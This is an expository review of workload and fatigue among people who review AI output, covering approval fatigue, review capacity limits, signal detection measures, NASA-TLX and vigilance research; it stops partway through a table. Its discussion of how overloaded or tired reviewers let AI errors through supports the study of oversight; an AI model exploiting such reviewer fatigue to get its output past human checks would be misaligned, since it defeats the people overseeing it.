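# Workload and fatigue in human review of AI output: measurement, models and ethical risks

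## Human review of AI output and why tiredness matters to it

In human review of AI output, a person checks, corrects, approves or rejects what an artificial intelligence system has produced, before or after it takes effect. A radiologist who checks a program's reading of a brain scan does this work, as does a programmer who reads code that a language model wrote. Lawmakers rely on such review, for example in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which calls for people to oversee high-risk systems. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that rules of this kind assume reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is.

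Reviewers have limited hours, and they may judge the last case of the day differently from the first. Researchers disagree about whether people get worse as they go on, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they use the same few words for different things.

### What reviewers actually do

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce risk. This definition covers jobs that feel quite different to do.

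One kind of review is approving the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. Agents often ask for approval before they run a command or send a message. Each answer takes seconds and is nearly always yes, so the load comes from the interruptions and repetition. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, a failure known as "approval fatigue". It is a form of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings or requests when there are many of them or most are uninformative, and it can affect even a well-rested person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

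Correcting drafts is slower and heavier work. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe colleagues who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and pass it to an expert, who then spends hours reading, fixing and rewriting it. By their account, a report's author used to do about 80 percent of the work and the reviewer 20, but now the author does less than 20 percent and the reviewer more than 80. The ratio is illustrative, not measured, because it comes from impressions from an industry panel and conversations with organisations. According to Naito, such reading is hard partly because the reviewer has to work out whether a passage is a fact, inference, opinion or calculation before checking it. Each has its own standard, and a fluent draft mixes them freely.

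A third kind of reviewer decides the cases that the AI system hands over, a process called deferral. Microsoft has argued, in a response to a US government consultation that the Singapore Consensus mentions, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. That reduces the number of cases, but it also removes the easy ones that gave the reviewer a rest. Gaube and colleagues add that a person who takes over needs to know what has happened so far. Twenty deferred cases can therefore be more demanding than a hundred routine ones.

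Finally, some people watch for rare failures in a system that nearly always works, and their problem is having too little to do. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long passive monitoring because they cannot sustain vigilance well. Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for the way people detect fewer rare targets as time goes on.

### Workload, fatigue, sleepiness and boredom

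Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to that person's capacity at the time, so the same queue can be a heavier workload in the late afternoon than in the morning. Cumulative workload is the amount of review a person has done since the start of a session or shift, measured in cases, minutes or weighted effort. Time on task is how long, or for how many cases, the person has worked since their last break. When a reviewer returns from lunch, their time on task is zero, but their cumulative workload still includes the whole morning's work.

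Fatigue is a state that follows sustained work or lack of sleep. People feel it as tiredness, and it sometimes shows as worse or slower performance. *Seafarer fatigue*, a review of research on ships' crews, quotes the view that fatigue has no universally accepted objective definition, and the official definitions it compares mostly describe a loss of capacity or performance. Defining fatigue that way settles in advance whether tired people perform worse.

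Sleepiness overlaps with fatigue but has other causes. In *Fatigue in Aviation*, a review of fatigue among pilots, Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues (2021) trace sleepiness mainly to lost sleep, long hours awake and a disrupted body clock, and mental fatigue mainly to time on task and cognitive workload. In *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two. Forty people, nearly all firefighters, police officers or soldiers, did easy and hard versions of three computer tasks. In a separate study, 27 people did the tasks in the evening and again after about two hours' sleep. The hard version worsened performance and raised ratings of workload and fatigue. Short sleep mainly raised drowsiness and mind wandering, with smaller effects on performance that varied by task. The fatigue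 score included every item of the workload questionnaire, so it was more or less bound to rise with workload, which makes the separation a little less clear than these results suggest.

Boredom is easy to mistake for either. *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* defines it as an unpleasant state in which someone wants to do something meaningful but feels unable to. It comes from too little challenge, and according to *The state of boredom* it disappears when the person stops the boring activity. Fatigue, however, requires recovery. In *The effects of active recovery and meditation on perceived fatigue*, average mental fatigue ratings rose from 24.9 to 50.8 over a demanding task and fell to 26.7 after a recovery period.

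Too much work and too little can both cause fatigue, which Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues call active and passive fatigue respectively. Overload tends to bring distress and poor sleep afterwards, while underload brings low motivation and can reveal existing sleepiness. Correcting drafts tends to cause active fatigue, and watching for rare failures tends to cause passive fatigue. Time on task alone is a poor guide to either. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* notes that a short task can also tire people if it demands enough mental effort.

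### Session, shift and run of days

Evidence about tiredness comes on three time scales, and a good deal of confusion follows from mixing them.

A session lasts up to about two hours without a real break. Attention, mental fatigue and boredom can change in that time, and a rest undoes much of the change.

A shift lasts eight to twelve hours and normally includes breaks. Between nine in the morning and four in the afternoon, a reviewer not only completes more cases but also spends more hours awake and moves to a different point in the body clock's daily cycle. A US accident-investigation study cited by Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues found that flight crews awake for over 13 hours made 40 percent more errors than crews awake for about five.

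Lost sleep adds up over consecutive days, and a coffee break does not make up for it. In another study from the same review, average sleep fell from 7.8 hours a night to under six during a seven-day duty period, a total loss of 15 hours.

*Modelling the Relationship between the Nature of Work Factors and Driving Performance* reports how accident risk changes over several timescales. Risk rises roughly linearly over the first two hours of driving. It is 13 percent higher for ten-hour shifts than for eight-hour shifts, and 27 percent higher for twelve-hour shifts. Over successive night shifts, it rises by 6, 17 and 36 percent on the second, third and fourth nights. Many of these accident risks come from physical work, and they are not error rates for people checking text on a screen. Longer shifts are not always worse, either. In *Working hours and health*, Härmä, Kecklund and Tucker (2024)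 describe a randomised trial among police officers whose results favoured ten-hour shifts over eight-hour ones, but did not favour twelve-hour shifts.

A decline in performance over 40 unbroken minutes in a laboratory therefore predicts little about performance in the seventh hour of a shift with breaks, and a steady error rate across such a shift does not refute the laboratory result.

### Seeing less, or demanding more evidence

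Flagging a faulty output is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. Sensitivity, in the medical sense, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, so flagging 80 out of 100 is a sensitivity of 80 percent.

Sensitivity can fall for two quite different reasons, and signal detection theory separates them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give a short introduction to the theory, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Suppose every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Faulty outputs give more on average, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, or how well the reviewer can tell faulty from sound. The decision threshold, written c, is how much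 evidence the reviewer requires before flagging. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher c means a more conservative reviewer, with fewer false alarms and fewer hits. The invented numbers below are for a reviewer who reads 200 drafts, 100 with an error and 100 without.

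| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total flags | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, seeing less | 60 | 40 | 24 | 84 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Later, demanding more evidence | 60 | 40 | 3 | 63 | 2.13 | 0.81 |

In both later rows, the reviewer flags fewer drafts than at the start and catches 60 errors, but the rows differ in false alarms. False alarms increase when discrimination drops, because the reviewer confuses sound drafts with faulty ones, and nearly disappear when the threshold rises.

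Skinner and Giesbrecht complain that vigilance research has mostly reported only detection rates, but these rates can't show which of the two has happened. Counting false alarms as well doesn't help if there were hardly any to begin with, because the number can't fall much further. The number of flags is also unreliable. With only ten errors in 1,000 drafts and the same rates as in the table, the reviewer who sees less would go from 107 flags to 244.

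An employer's response should depend on whether a reviewer has become worse at telling errors from correct output or has raised the threshold for flagging an error. A break might restore the ability to tell them apart. A raised threshold may call for new instructions, or for no change if the reviewer has correctly learned that errors are rare and false alarms have serious consequences.

### More output than hours

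Tiredness would matter less if reviewers had time to spare. A system that produces 1,200 items a day, each needing two minutes of a person's attention, would require 40 hours of review a day, not counting breaks or second checks. Five people on eight-hour shifts would have to review without stopping to finish the work.

Naito states the general rule as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. C counts only time spent reviewing at the depth the institution requires, and fatigue or overload can push it below its nominal value. If the five reviewers can each sustain that depth for six hours, C is 30 hours, but 1,200 items at two minutes each need 40. The reviewers would have to leave 300 items unread or spend only a minute and a half on each item.

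This kind of overload is hard to detect from a review team's own records. Suppose 5 percent of the items are wrong, which makes 60 errors a day, and overload cuts the detection rate from 80 to 60 percent. Missed errors double from 12 to 24, while the errors that reviewers catch and log fall from 48 to 36. To a manager reading the log, the AI system appears to have improved.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that fits it. When promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Hiring reviewers helps for a while, but if the load grows by 30 percent a year, it cancels out a doubling of their capacity in 2.6 years.

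In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed one software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Merged changes were not reversed more often, but reversals are a coarse measure that misses slower kinds of damage.

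One enthusiastic company with no cap on its AI spending is limited evidence for a general pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and finds a milder effect. The review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI use than for other changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

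None of this yet shows that reviewers are tired. Silent approvals may come from exhaustion, lack of time, or a sensible decision to trust the automated checks that the company had added, and monthly totals cannot distinguish between these causes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for both agents that outpace their reviewers and "decision fatigue" from repeated approval requests. But more staff would fix a lack of time, whereas a reviewer worn down by repeated requests needs a rest or fewer requests.

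### Why a fixed price per review falls short

An obvious way to make an AI system use people's time sparingly is to charge it for each request, say two minutes of a reviewer's wage. The system then sends a request only when the answer is worth more than the charge.

Assuming that every request takes the same effort ignores how much requests differ. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured the effort people put into working with an AI system by counting the text they wrote plus half the text they had to read. Among travel-planning sessions that reached the same top quality, the most laborious took about 70 times as much effort as the lightest. Better measurement can account for these differences, but even this measure starts from zero with each session, so it leaves out any fatigue a person carries over from earlier work.

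If each review makes the next one slightly less careful, the full burden of a request includes the errors that the reviewer will miss later because of it. This added burden depends on what the reviewer has already done and what is still to come. Assigning every request the same fixed burden ignores this, because it treats sixty requests in one hour the same as sixty across a week. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument about coding agents. Each request uses some of the reviewer's attention and makes them more likely to approve without checking, so a system that asks about everything can end up less safe than one that asks less often.

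The argument applies directly to learning to defer, the training of AI systems to choose which cases to hand to a person. A system that assigns the same penalty to every human review will send a trivial question as readily in the reviewer's seventh hour of work as in the first, and will never hold one back to keep the reviewer fresh for something serious. This does no harm if earlier reviews do not affect later ones.

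## How workload and fatigue are measured

Questionnaires record how reviewers feel, sensors record their physical responses, and test cases measure how many errors they catch. These measures often correlate weakly. A reviewer who feels fine can miss a third of the errors, and exhaustion doesn't always reduce the number caught. A study's findings therefore depend partly on which measure it uses.

*Evaluating mental workload* (Bartolomei, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available tools using the definitions in the international standard ISO 10075. The standard classes monotony and reduced vigilance as "fatigue-like states", which a change of task can relieve without rest. Few instruments can separate these states from fatigue, which makes it hard for a manager to decide whether to give a reviewer a break or different work.

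### NASA-TLX

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* started with ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The finished questionnaire has six scales. Each is a line with 20 equal intervals, scored from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

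The rater then sees all 15 possible pairs of the six scale names and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the rater picks it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. The invented figures below are for a reviewer who has spent an afternoon correcting AI drafts.

| Scale | What the rater judges | Rating | Weight | Product |
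|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the work took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure there was | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | How well they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well | 65 | 3 | 195 |
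| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 55 | 2 | 110 |
| Total | | 320 | 15 | 1,025 |

The weighted score is 1,025 / 15, or 68.3. Many researchers now skip the pairwise comparisons and simply average the six ratings. This average, called the Raw TLX, is 320 / 6 here, or 53.3. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which has a weight of zero in the first score and one-sixth in the second. According to *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025), some research has found the two versions so highly correlated that the weights are redundant, but the scores can still differ a lot in particular cases.

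Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, favour the raw version over the weighted one. They point out that the weighted version's pairwise comparisons force a consistent rater to give the top scale exactly a third of the total weight and the bottom scale none, whatever their real importance. They also examined 75 papers from the main conference on human–computer interaction. Only 14 explicitly reported using the raw version and two the weighted one, so scores from different studies may have been calculated differently.

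A reviewer can fill in the six ratings in a minute or so, which makes hourly readings practical. In its manual, NASA allows ratings during a task, after each part or at the end, and one set of weights can be used for many versions of the same task. The period a rating covers is less clear. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework that separates workload at each moment from its peak, its average and its accumulated total. All four influence a single rating, in unknown proportions. A reviewer who rates a whole morning at 60 may mostly be remembering one very demanding half-hour, so adding up such ratings is a poor way to measure cumulative workload.

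Other factors also affect the score. In work that Babaei and colleagues cite, people gave higher ratings on a computer than on paper, and two groups who only waited scored 12.0 and 14.8. The performance scale runs from good to poor while the others run from low to high, and NASA acknowledges that this order has confused people.

NASA-TLX was also never meant to measure fatigue. An earlier version had a fatigue scale, and NASA dropped it as irrelevant to workload.

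### Whether the ratings can be averaged

In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) object to both ways of calculating an overall score. They found that one person's ratings are only ordinal, so 80 means more than 60, but the difference between 60 and 80 need not equal the difference between 40 and 60. They found that each scale can usually be treated as evenly spaced for groups, but they still judge the combined score meaningless.

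Suppose a reviewer rates mental demand 40 and frustration 80 on Monday, then rates both 65 on Tuesday. The averages are 60 and 65, so Tuesday looks worse. But if the frustration rating of 80 would be 95 on an evenly spaced scale, Monday's average becomes 67.5 and Monday looks worse. The ratings don't show which order is right. Bolton and colleagues recommend that analysts treat the six scales separately.

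Babaei and colleagues, who criticize NASA-TLX in other ways, hold that anyone who uses it to measure workload must calculate the overall score, because its designers chose the scales for their correlation with overall workload. For human review, the separate scales still seem more useful, because high time pressure and high frustration call for different remedies. For example, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) found in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* that people who corrected trained AI drones faced lower mental and temporal demand than people who controlled all the drones themselves.

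Babaei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 98 people typed with a single key while the computer highlighted groups of letters in turn. Half the participants had one second to respond to each highlight, and the rest had half a second. The faster version took about twice as many highlights per character (11.8 against 5.6), but its average rating was slightly, though not significantly, lower (48 against 52). Babaei and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire may be insensitive. But multiplying highlights by their duration gives about 5.9 seconds per character for the fast version and 5.6 for the slow one, so the two may not have felt very different. Each person also tried only one speed, and so had nothing to compare it with.

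A better reason for caution is that the ratings in the same experiment had a correlation of only −0.23 with typing performance, so the two share about 5 percent of their variation. One explanation is that people work harder to keep their results up. *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* (de Waard and Lewis-Evans, 2014) compares this with lifting an object, where anyone can measure the force it takes, but how hard the lift is depends on the lifter's fitness and training.

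### Sleepiness, reaction time and spare capacity

Single questions are quicker than NASA-TLX, so people can answer them more often. In *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics*, Wang, Xiao and Mueller (2026) collected repeated ratings of mental effort during work and rest. They call the result "perceived strain" and treat fatigue as a later consequence of sustained effort.

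Reviewers can also rate their own sleepiness. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale has nine points, from extremely alert to fighting sleep, and the Stanford Sleepiness Scale has seven. Either takes a few seconds, so a reviewer could answer one every half-hour. Time of day, coffee, bright light and a short walk all affect the rating. After several nights of short sleep, people also become poor judges of their own state, and their ratings tend to level off while their reactions keep slowing.

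The psychomotor vigilance test measures reaction time. For ten minutes, a person watches a screen and presses a button whenever a signal appears, at random intervals of two to ten seconds. Researchers usually count lapses, which are responses slower than half a second. The test is highly sensitive to sleep loss, and people improve very little with practice, so researchers can repeat it. However, an hourly test would take 80 minutes out of an eight-hour shift, and the three-minute versions are less sensitive. Boredom with the test also slows responses. Slow reactions do not necessarily mean poor review, since a reviewer with enough time may still find a wrong clause in a contract.

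Secondary tasks measure spare mental capacity. The reviewer responds to an occasional tone while checking drafts, and slower responses suggest that the drafts are taking up more of their attention. This can give a reading every few seconds. As Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic TLX*, the main drawback is that the extra task adds to the workload it is supposed to measure. The task can also miss some of the load, because hearing and reading draw on partly separate mental resources. Both problems make the method better suited to a laboratory than to an ordinary shift.

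### Eyes, heart and brain

Sensors can take readings all day without interrupting anyone, but each signal has other causes besides workload.

Pupils widen slightly with mental effort, but they widen far more when the screen gets darker. People blink less during demanding visual work, and their blinks become longer when they are drowsy, but dry air and contact lenses also affect blinking. Gaze tracking is unusually relevant to checking text because it can show whether a reviewer's eyes reached the faulty passage, although it can't show whether the reviewer noticed the fault.

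Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to shrink under mental effort. A reading usually needs a few minutes of data, and breathing, posture, caffeine and exercise all affect it. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can follow changes within seconds. Slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen with effort, and alpha waves with drowsiness. Eye movements and jaw clenching contaminate the recording. Kuo and colleagues report no consensus on which bodily signal most reliably measures workload.

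Even a clean signal can mislead. In the definitions Bartolomei and colleagues use, monotony goes with lower bodily activation, while "mental satiation", an angry rejection of repetitive work, often goes with higher activation. A monitor that detects only drowsiness would therefore miss a reviewer who approves everything out of irritation with the job.

Researchers usually train a classifier to turn these signals into a workload level, and the results depend heavily on how they test it. *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* covers pilots in real flight training and reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false ones and weights each class equally. The average was 0.769 when the training data included the same pilots, but it was 0.22 lower, or about 0.55, for pilots who were not in the training data.

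The study gives little support for the idea that each person needs a personal calibration. The higher scores came from a test in which data from the same stretch of flight could appear in both the training and the test set. When the researchers held out whole stretches from a pilot whose other flying was in the training set, the best score for stress was only 0.529.

*Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, a systematic review, describes how classifiers can appear to measure workload when they are detecting something else. One popular dataset has one work session and one rest session per person, with one workload rating for each session. A classifier can score well on it by recognizing the person from their EEG and reproducing that person's rating. When a harder task adds another activity, the classifier may detect that activity rather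 than the workload.

Less cumbersome equipment is being developed. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* reports average accuracy above 70 percent in distinguishing low from high workload during mental arithmetic and finger tapping. This is better than guessing, but up to three in ten readings would still be wrong, and the tasks were much simpler than checking a report.

### Traces left by the work

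Review software already records how long each case took, what the reviewer decided and what they changed. Collecting this data takes none of the reviewer's time, but using it to manage staff raises problems.

Time per case, approval rate and number of edits are hard to interpret as measures of fatigue. Time per case falls when reviewers skim, but also when they get better at the work or the cases get easier. A rising approval rate or a falling number of edits can mean less care or better AI output. If hard cases tend to arrive in the morning, reviewers will seem to speed up every afternoon. Sending cases to reviewers in random order removes this last problem, but not the others.

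When errors are rare, how often a reviewer disagrees with a second reader is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 percent of errors and wrongly flag 10 percent of sound drafts, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 drafts, ten of which contain an error, they would disagree about roughly 181, and only about three of those would contain an error. If one reviewer's detection rate fell to 60 percent, the number of disagreements would rise by only about one.

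Planted test cases, where the employer already knows the right answer, are the most direct measure of whether a reviewer still catches errors, but many are needed. To have an 80 percent chance, at the usual significance level, of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80 to 70 percent between the first and last hour of a shift, an employer would need about 290 planted errors in each of those hours. At five an hour, one reviewer would need 58 shifts to supply that data. A team of 58 could supply the same amount in a day, so the method is much better for finding out whether reviewers in general tire than whether a particular person is tired now. Planting many errors also changes the job, because reviewers who see errors more often may become readier to flag them, and some will learn to recognize the planted ones.

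### Estimating workload without asking the person

Kuo and colleagues tried to predict NASA-TLX ratings for a task before anyone does it. They recruited 162 people, 54 for each of three tasks: drafting an email from an attachment, buying items on a mock website, and solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did a basic version of their task, a more complex version, and a poorly presented version, with flaws such as dense blocks of text or product names that appeared only under the cursor. AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks under four kinds of prompt, which varied whether the agent answered as an AI or as an imagined human, and whether it read the materials or carried out the task before rating it.

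Agents that imagined being human and carried out the task came closest to people's ratings, with the highest correlation, 0.834, in the chatbot task. That figure slightly overstates the agreement because it compares averages for all six scales together. Simply rating desk work as more mental than physical raises the correlation somewhat.

The agents' scores were far from people's on the text-based tasks. On a total out of 600, people gave the basic email task 288 and the best-prompted agents gave it 57. Kuo and colleagues could correct much of this kind of error by rescaling, but rescaling can't fix a wrong ranking. People rated the badly presented website harder than the complex one (201 against 158), while the same agents rated the complex one harder (185 against 150). The agents' explanations never mentioned the hidden product names, which may be part of the reason. Kuo and colleagues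 therefore trust the agents more to compare a task with a modified version of itself than to compare two different modifications.

A forecast like this could help estimate how demanding a case is before a human reviewer opens it, but it doesn't describe the reviewer's state. Participants in the experiment also worked for only about 16 to 34 minutes on average, far less than a shift.

A simpler method is to count tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Imai and colleagues measure user effort this way. They give the AI's text half weight because reading is faster than writing, and their main findings held up with other weights. They applied the measure to sessions of travel planning, data analysis and literature review, and to 42 new sessions in which people made a chart from a large dataset.

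If users felt this effort as a burden, they should give lower ratings to sessions that took more effort when the quality of the result is the same. Of six kinds of rating, only satisfaction clearly showed this pattern, and the correlation was weak (−0.24). In the chart task, people were more confident after sessions that took more effort (+0.41). Imai and colleagues conclude that ratings are a poor substitute for measuring effort. The same results could also mean that token counts miss much of what people find tiring.

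This measure works especially poorly for checking AI output. A reviewer who approves a long report with one word gets the same score whether they studied it for two hours or never opened it. Most of a reviewer's job is working out whether an answer is correct, and Imai and colleagues acknowledge that tokens do not capture attention, frustration or the effort this takes.

### The instruments compared

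| Instrument | Validity | Intrusiveness | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Fair for felt workload, best within one person; weak link to performance; not a fatigue scale | A minute or so per reading | Minutes to hours |
| Sleepiness or effort rating | Fair for the felt state; less so after several short nights | Seconds per reading | None |
| Psychomotor vigilance test | Good for effects of lost sleep; indirect for review accuracy | Three to ten minutes away from work | Minutes |
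| Secondary task | Fair for spare capacity; can miss load from reading | High, and adds workload | Seconds |
| Pupils, blinks and gaze | Mixed; light and dry air interfere | Camera or eye tracker | Seconds |
| Heart-rate variability | Weak on its own; many other causes | Wearable sensor | Minutes |
| EEG | Promising in laboratories; doubtful on new people and tasks | Headset or earpiece | Seconds |
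| Time, approvals and edits | Weak unless cases are comparable | None during work | None |
| Second reader | Weak when errors are rare | None for the first reader; doubles the labour | Hours to days |
| Planted test cases | Best for accuracy, if realistic and numerous | Some extra cases | Weeks for one person |
| Synthetic TLX | Fair for ranking some tasks; blind to the person's state | None | Available before the task |
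| Token counts | Rough for effort in conversation; poor for silent checking | None | None |

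## Laboratory experiments on long monitoring tasks

In a laboratory experiment on vigilance, every case is a planted test case, and the experimenter controls how often targets appear, how fast the cases come and when people rest. Psychologists have run hundreds of these experiments since the 1940s. People usually detect fewer targets as a session goes on, but psychologists disagree about why.

### Mackworth's clock

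During the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes the test he built, in which a black pointer moved around a blank clock face, 0.3 inches every second. Participants had to press a key when it occasionally jumped 0.6 inches instead. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred.

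Detection dropped after the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then declined more slowly. Shalev calls the drop drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, puts it at about 10 percent. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tried ways to prevent the decline in detection. People who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others kept watch while waiting for a telephone message. When it came after an hour, urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. But warning people to be on high alert at a particular time, and to expect more jumps then, made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, therefore attribute the improvement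 after the call to the interruption rather than the encouragement.

### Whether discrimination falls

Mackworth mainly measured the detection rate, which can fall either because observers discriminate signals less well or because they raise their decision threshold. In 1963, two teams used signal detection theory to test which explained the decline. Broadbent and Gregory found a higher threshold and no loss of discrimination, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a clear loss of discrimination.

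By the end of the 1970s, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman had a rule that seemed to reconcile such results. Under this rule, discrimination fell only when cases came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, some participants listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. Each task had a slow version, with 15 sounds a minute, and a fast one, with 30. The threshold appeared to rise in all four versions, but discrimination fell only in the fast version of the loudness task.

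See and colleagues tested Parasuraman's rule in a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions, which Klein and Feltmate summarise. They divided the fall in discrimination from the first to the last part of each session by a measure of random variation. The average effect was 0.71, and most conditions showed some loss. When people judged a physical change against a remembered standard, the effect was 0.38 at slow rates and 0.72 at fast ones, as the rule would predict. But discrimination also fell in many tasks where it should not have under the rule, and See and colleagues concluded that the loss was much more common than psychologists had believed.

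The evidence is thin for fairly slow tasks that use symbols rather than lights or tones, which are the tasks most like reading AI drafts. Only four conditions tested such tasks. One showed no effect, and the other three had an average effect of 0.78.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of the apparent loss is an artefact. When people make almost no false alarms, a higher threshold can lower only their hits, and the standard formulas then show worse discrimination even if it hasn't changed. In their experiment, people watched a stream of words and reported any four-legged animal. For half of them, the other words included a few animals without four legs, which people sometimes reported by mistake. Discrimination seemed to fall when it was calculated across all the words. When it was calculated from the animals alone, the threshold still rose but discrimination no longer fell. Klein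 and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real, but think it goes too far to dismiss every finding of lost discrimination. They also object that Thomson and colleagues ignore large parts of the earlier research.

### What the rival explanations predict

The depletion theory holds that watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the mind can restore it. If so, discrimination should fall over time, fall faster on demanding tasks, and recover only with rest. In 2014, See judged that this theory had the broadest support, though it troubled her that nobody could say exactly what the capacity is in the brain.

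Other psychologists attribute the decline in detection to monotony. In their view, people have as much capacity as before, but their attention drifts to their own thoughts, and they then miss even obvious targets. If so, a more engaging task should help, even if it is harder. In a 1984 experiment, people looked for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, and detected fewer as time went on. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detection improved over the session. Another team could not reproduce this improvement with complex tasks.

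A related theory holds that people can always direct their attention elsewhere, and that as a session goes on, they find the alternatives more attractive and give the task less attention. If so, more pay or interest should slow the decline, and a phone within reach should speed it up. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe new experiments in which motivation and interest reduced mind-wandering, media use and the decline in performance. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports an 18-minute task in which discrimination fell by 1.09 standardised units without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Feedback doesn't increase capacity, so these results count against a simple depletion theory. They don't refute it, because motivated people may work harder with the capacity they have left.

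The expectancy theory explains the decline in performance without fatigue. People start a session expecting more targets than there are, often because the practice round had more, and become more reluctant to report one as they learn how rare targets are. An analysis of 30 studies by the psychologist Craig supports this. Participants at first reported more targets than there were, and the number of reports then fell towards the true number. If the theory is right, false alarms should fall along with hits, and people who know the true rate from the start should not decline. However, the theory does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's breaks. Half an hour's rest restored performance completely, though it should not have made people forget how rare the double jumps were.

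Lupiáñez and colleagues do not favor any single explanation. Several of these processes could easily operate in the same person, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

### Three ways to miss the same error

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated the mechanisms by varying the target's strength and plotting how often people responded at each level. The resulting psychometric curve is S-shaped. A higher threshold for responding moves the curve sideways, worse discrimination makes it less steep, and lapses lower its ceiling, because someone who isn't paying attention misses strong targets as readily as weak ones.

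Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, write a model of this kind as an equation, which in slightly different symbols is

P(flag) = (1 − λ) × Φ((R − κ) / τ) + λ × π

Here R is the strength of the evidence, κ is the threshold and τ is the noise in the person's judgement. The lapse rate λ is the share of cases on which the person is not paying attention, and π is the chance that they flag such a case by guessing. Φ converts the result into a proportion.

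The table applies the equation to an invented reviewer. Sound outputs have a strength of 0, subtle errors 1, clear errors 2 and glaring errors 4. At the start, κ and τ are both 1 and there are no lapses. Each later row changes one thing: κ rises to 1.5, τ rises to 2, or the reviewer lapses on a fifth of cases and flags none of them.

| Reviewer | Sound outputs flagged | Subtle errors caught | Clear errors caught | Glaring errors caught |
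|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
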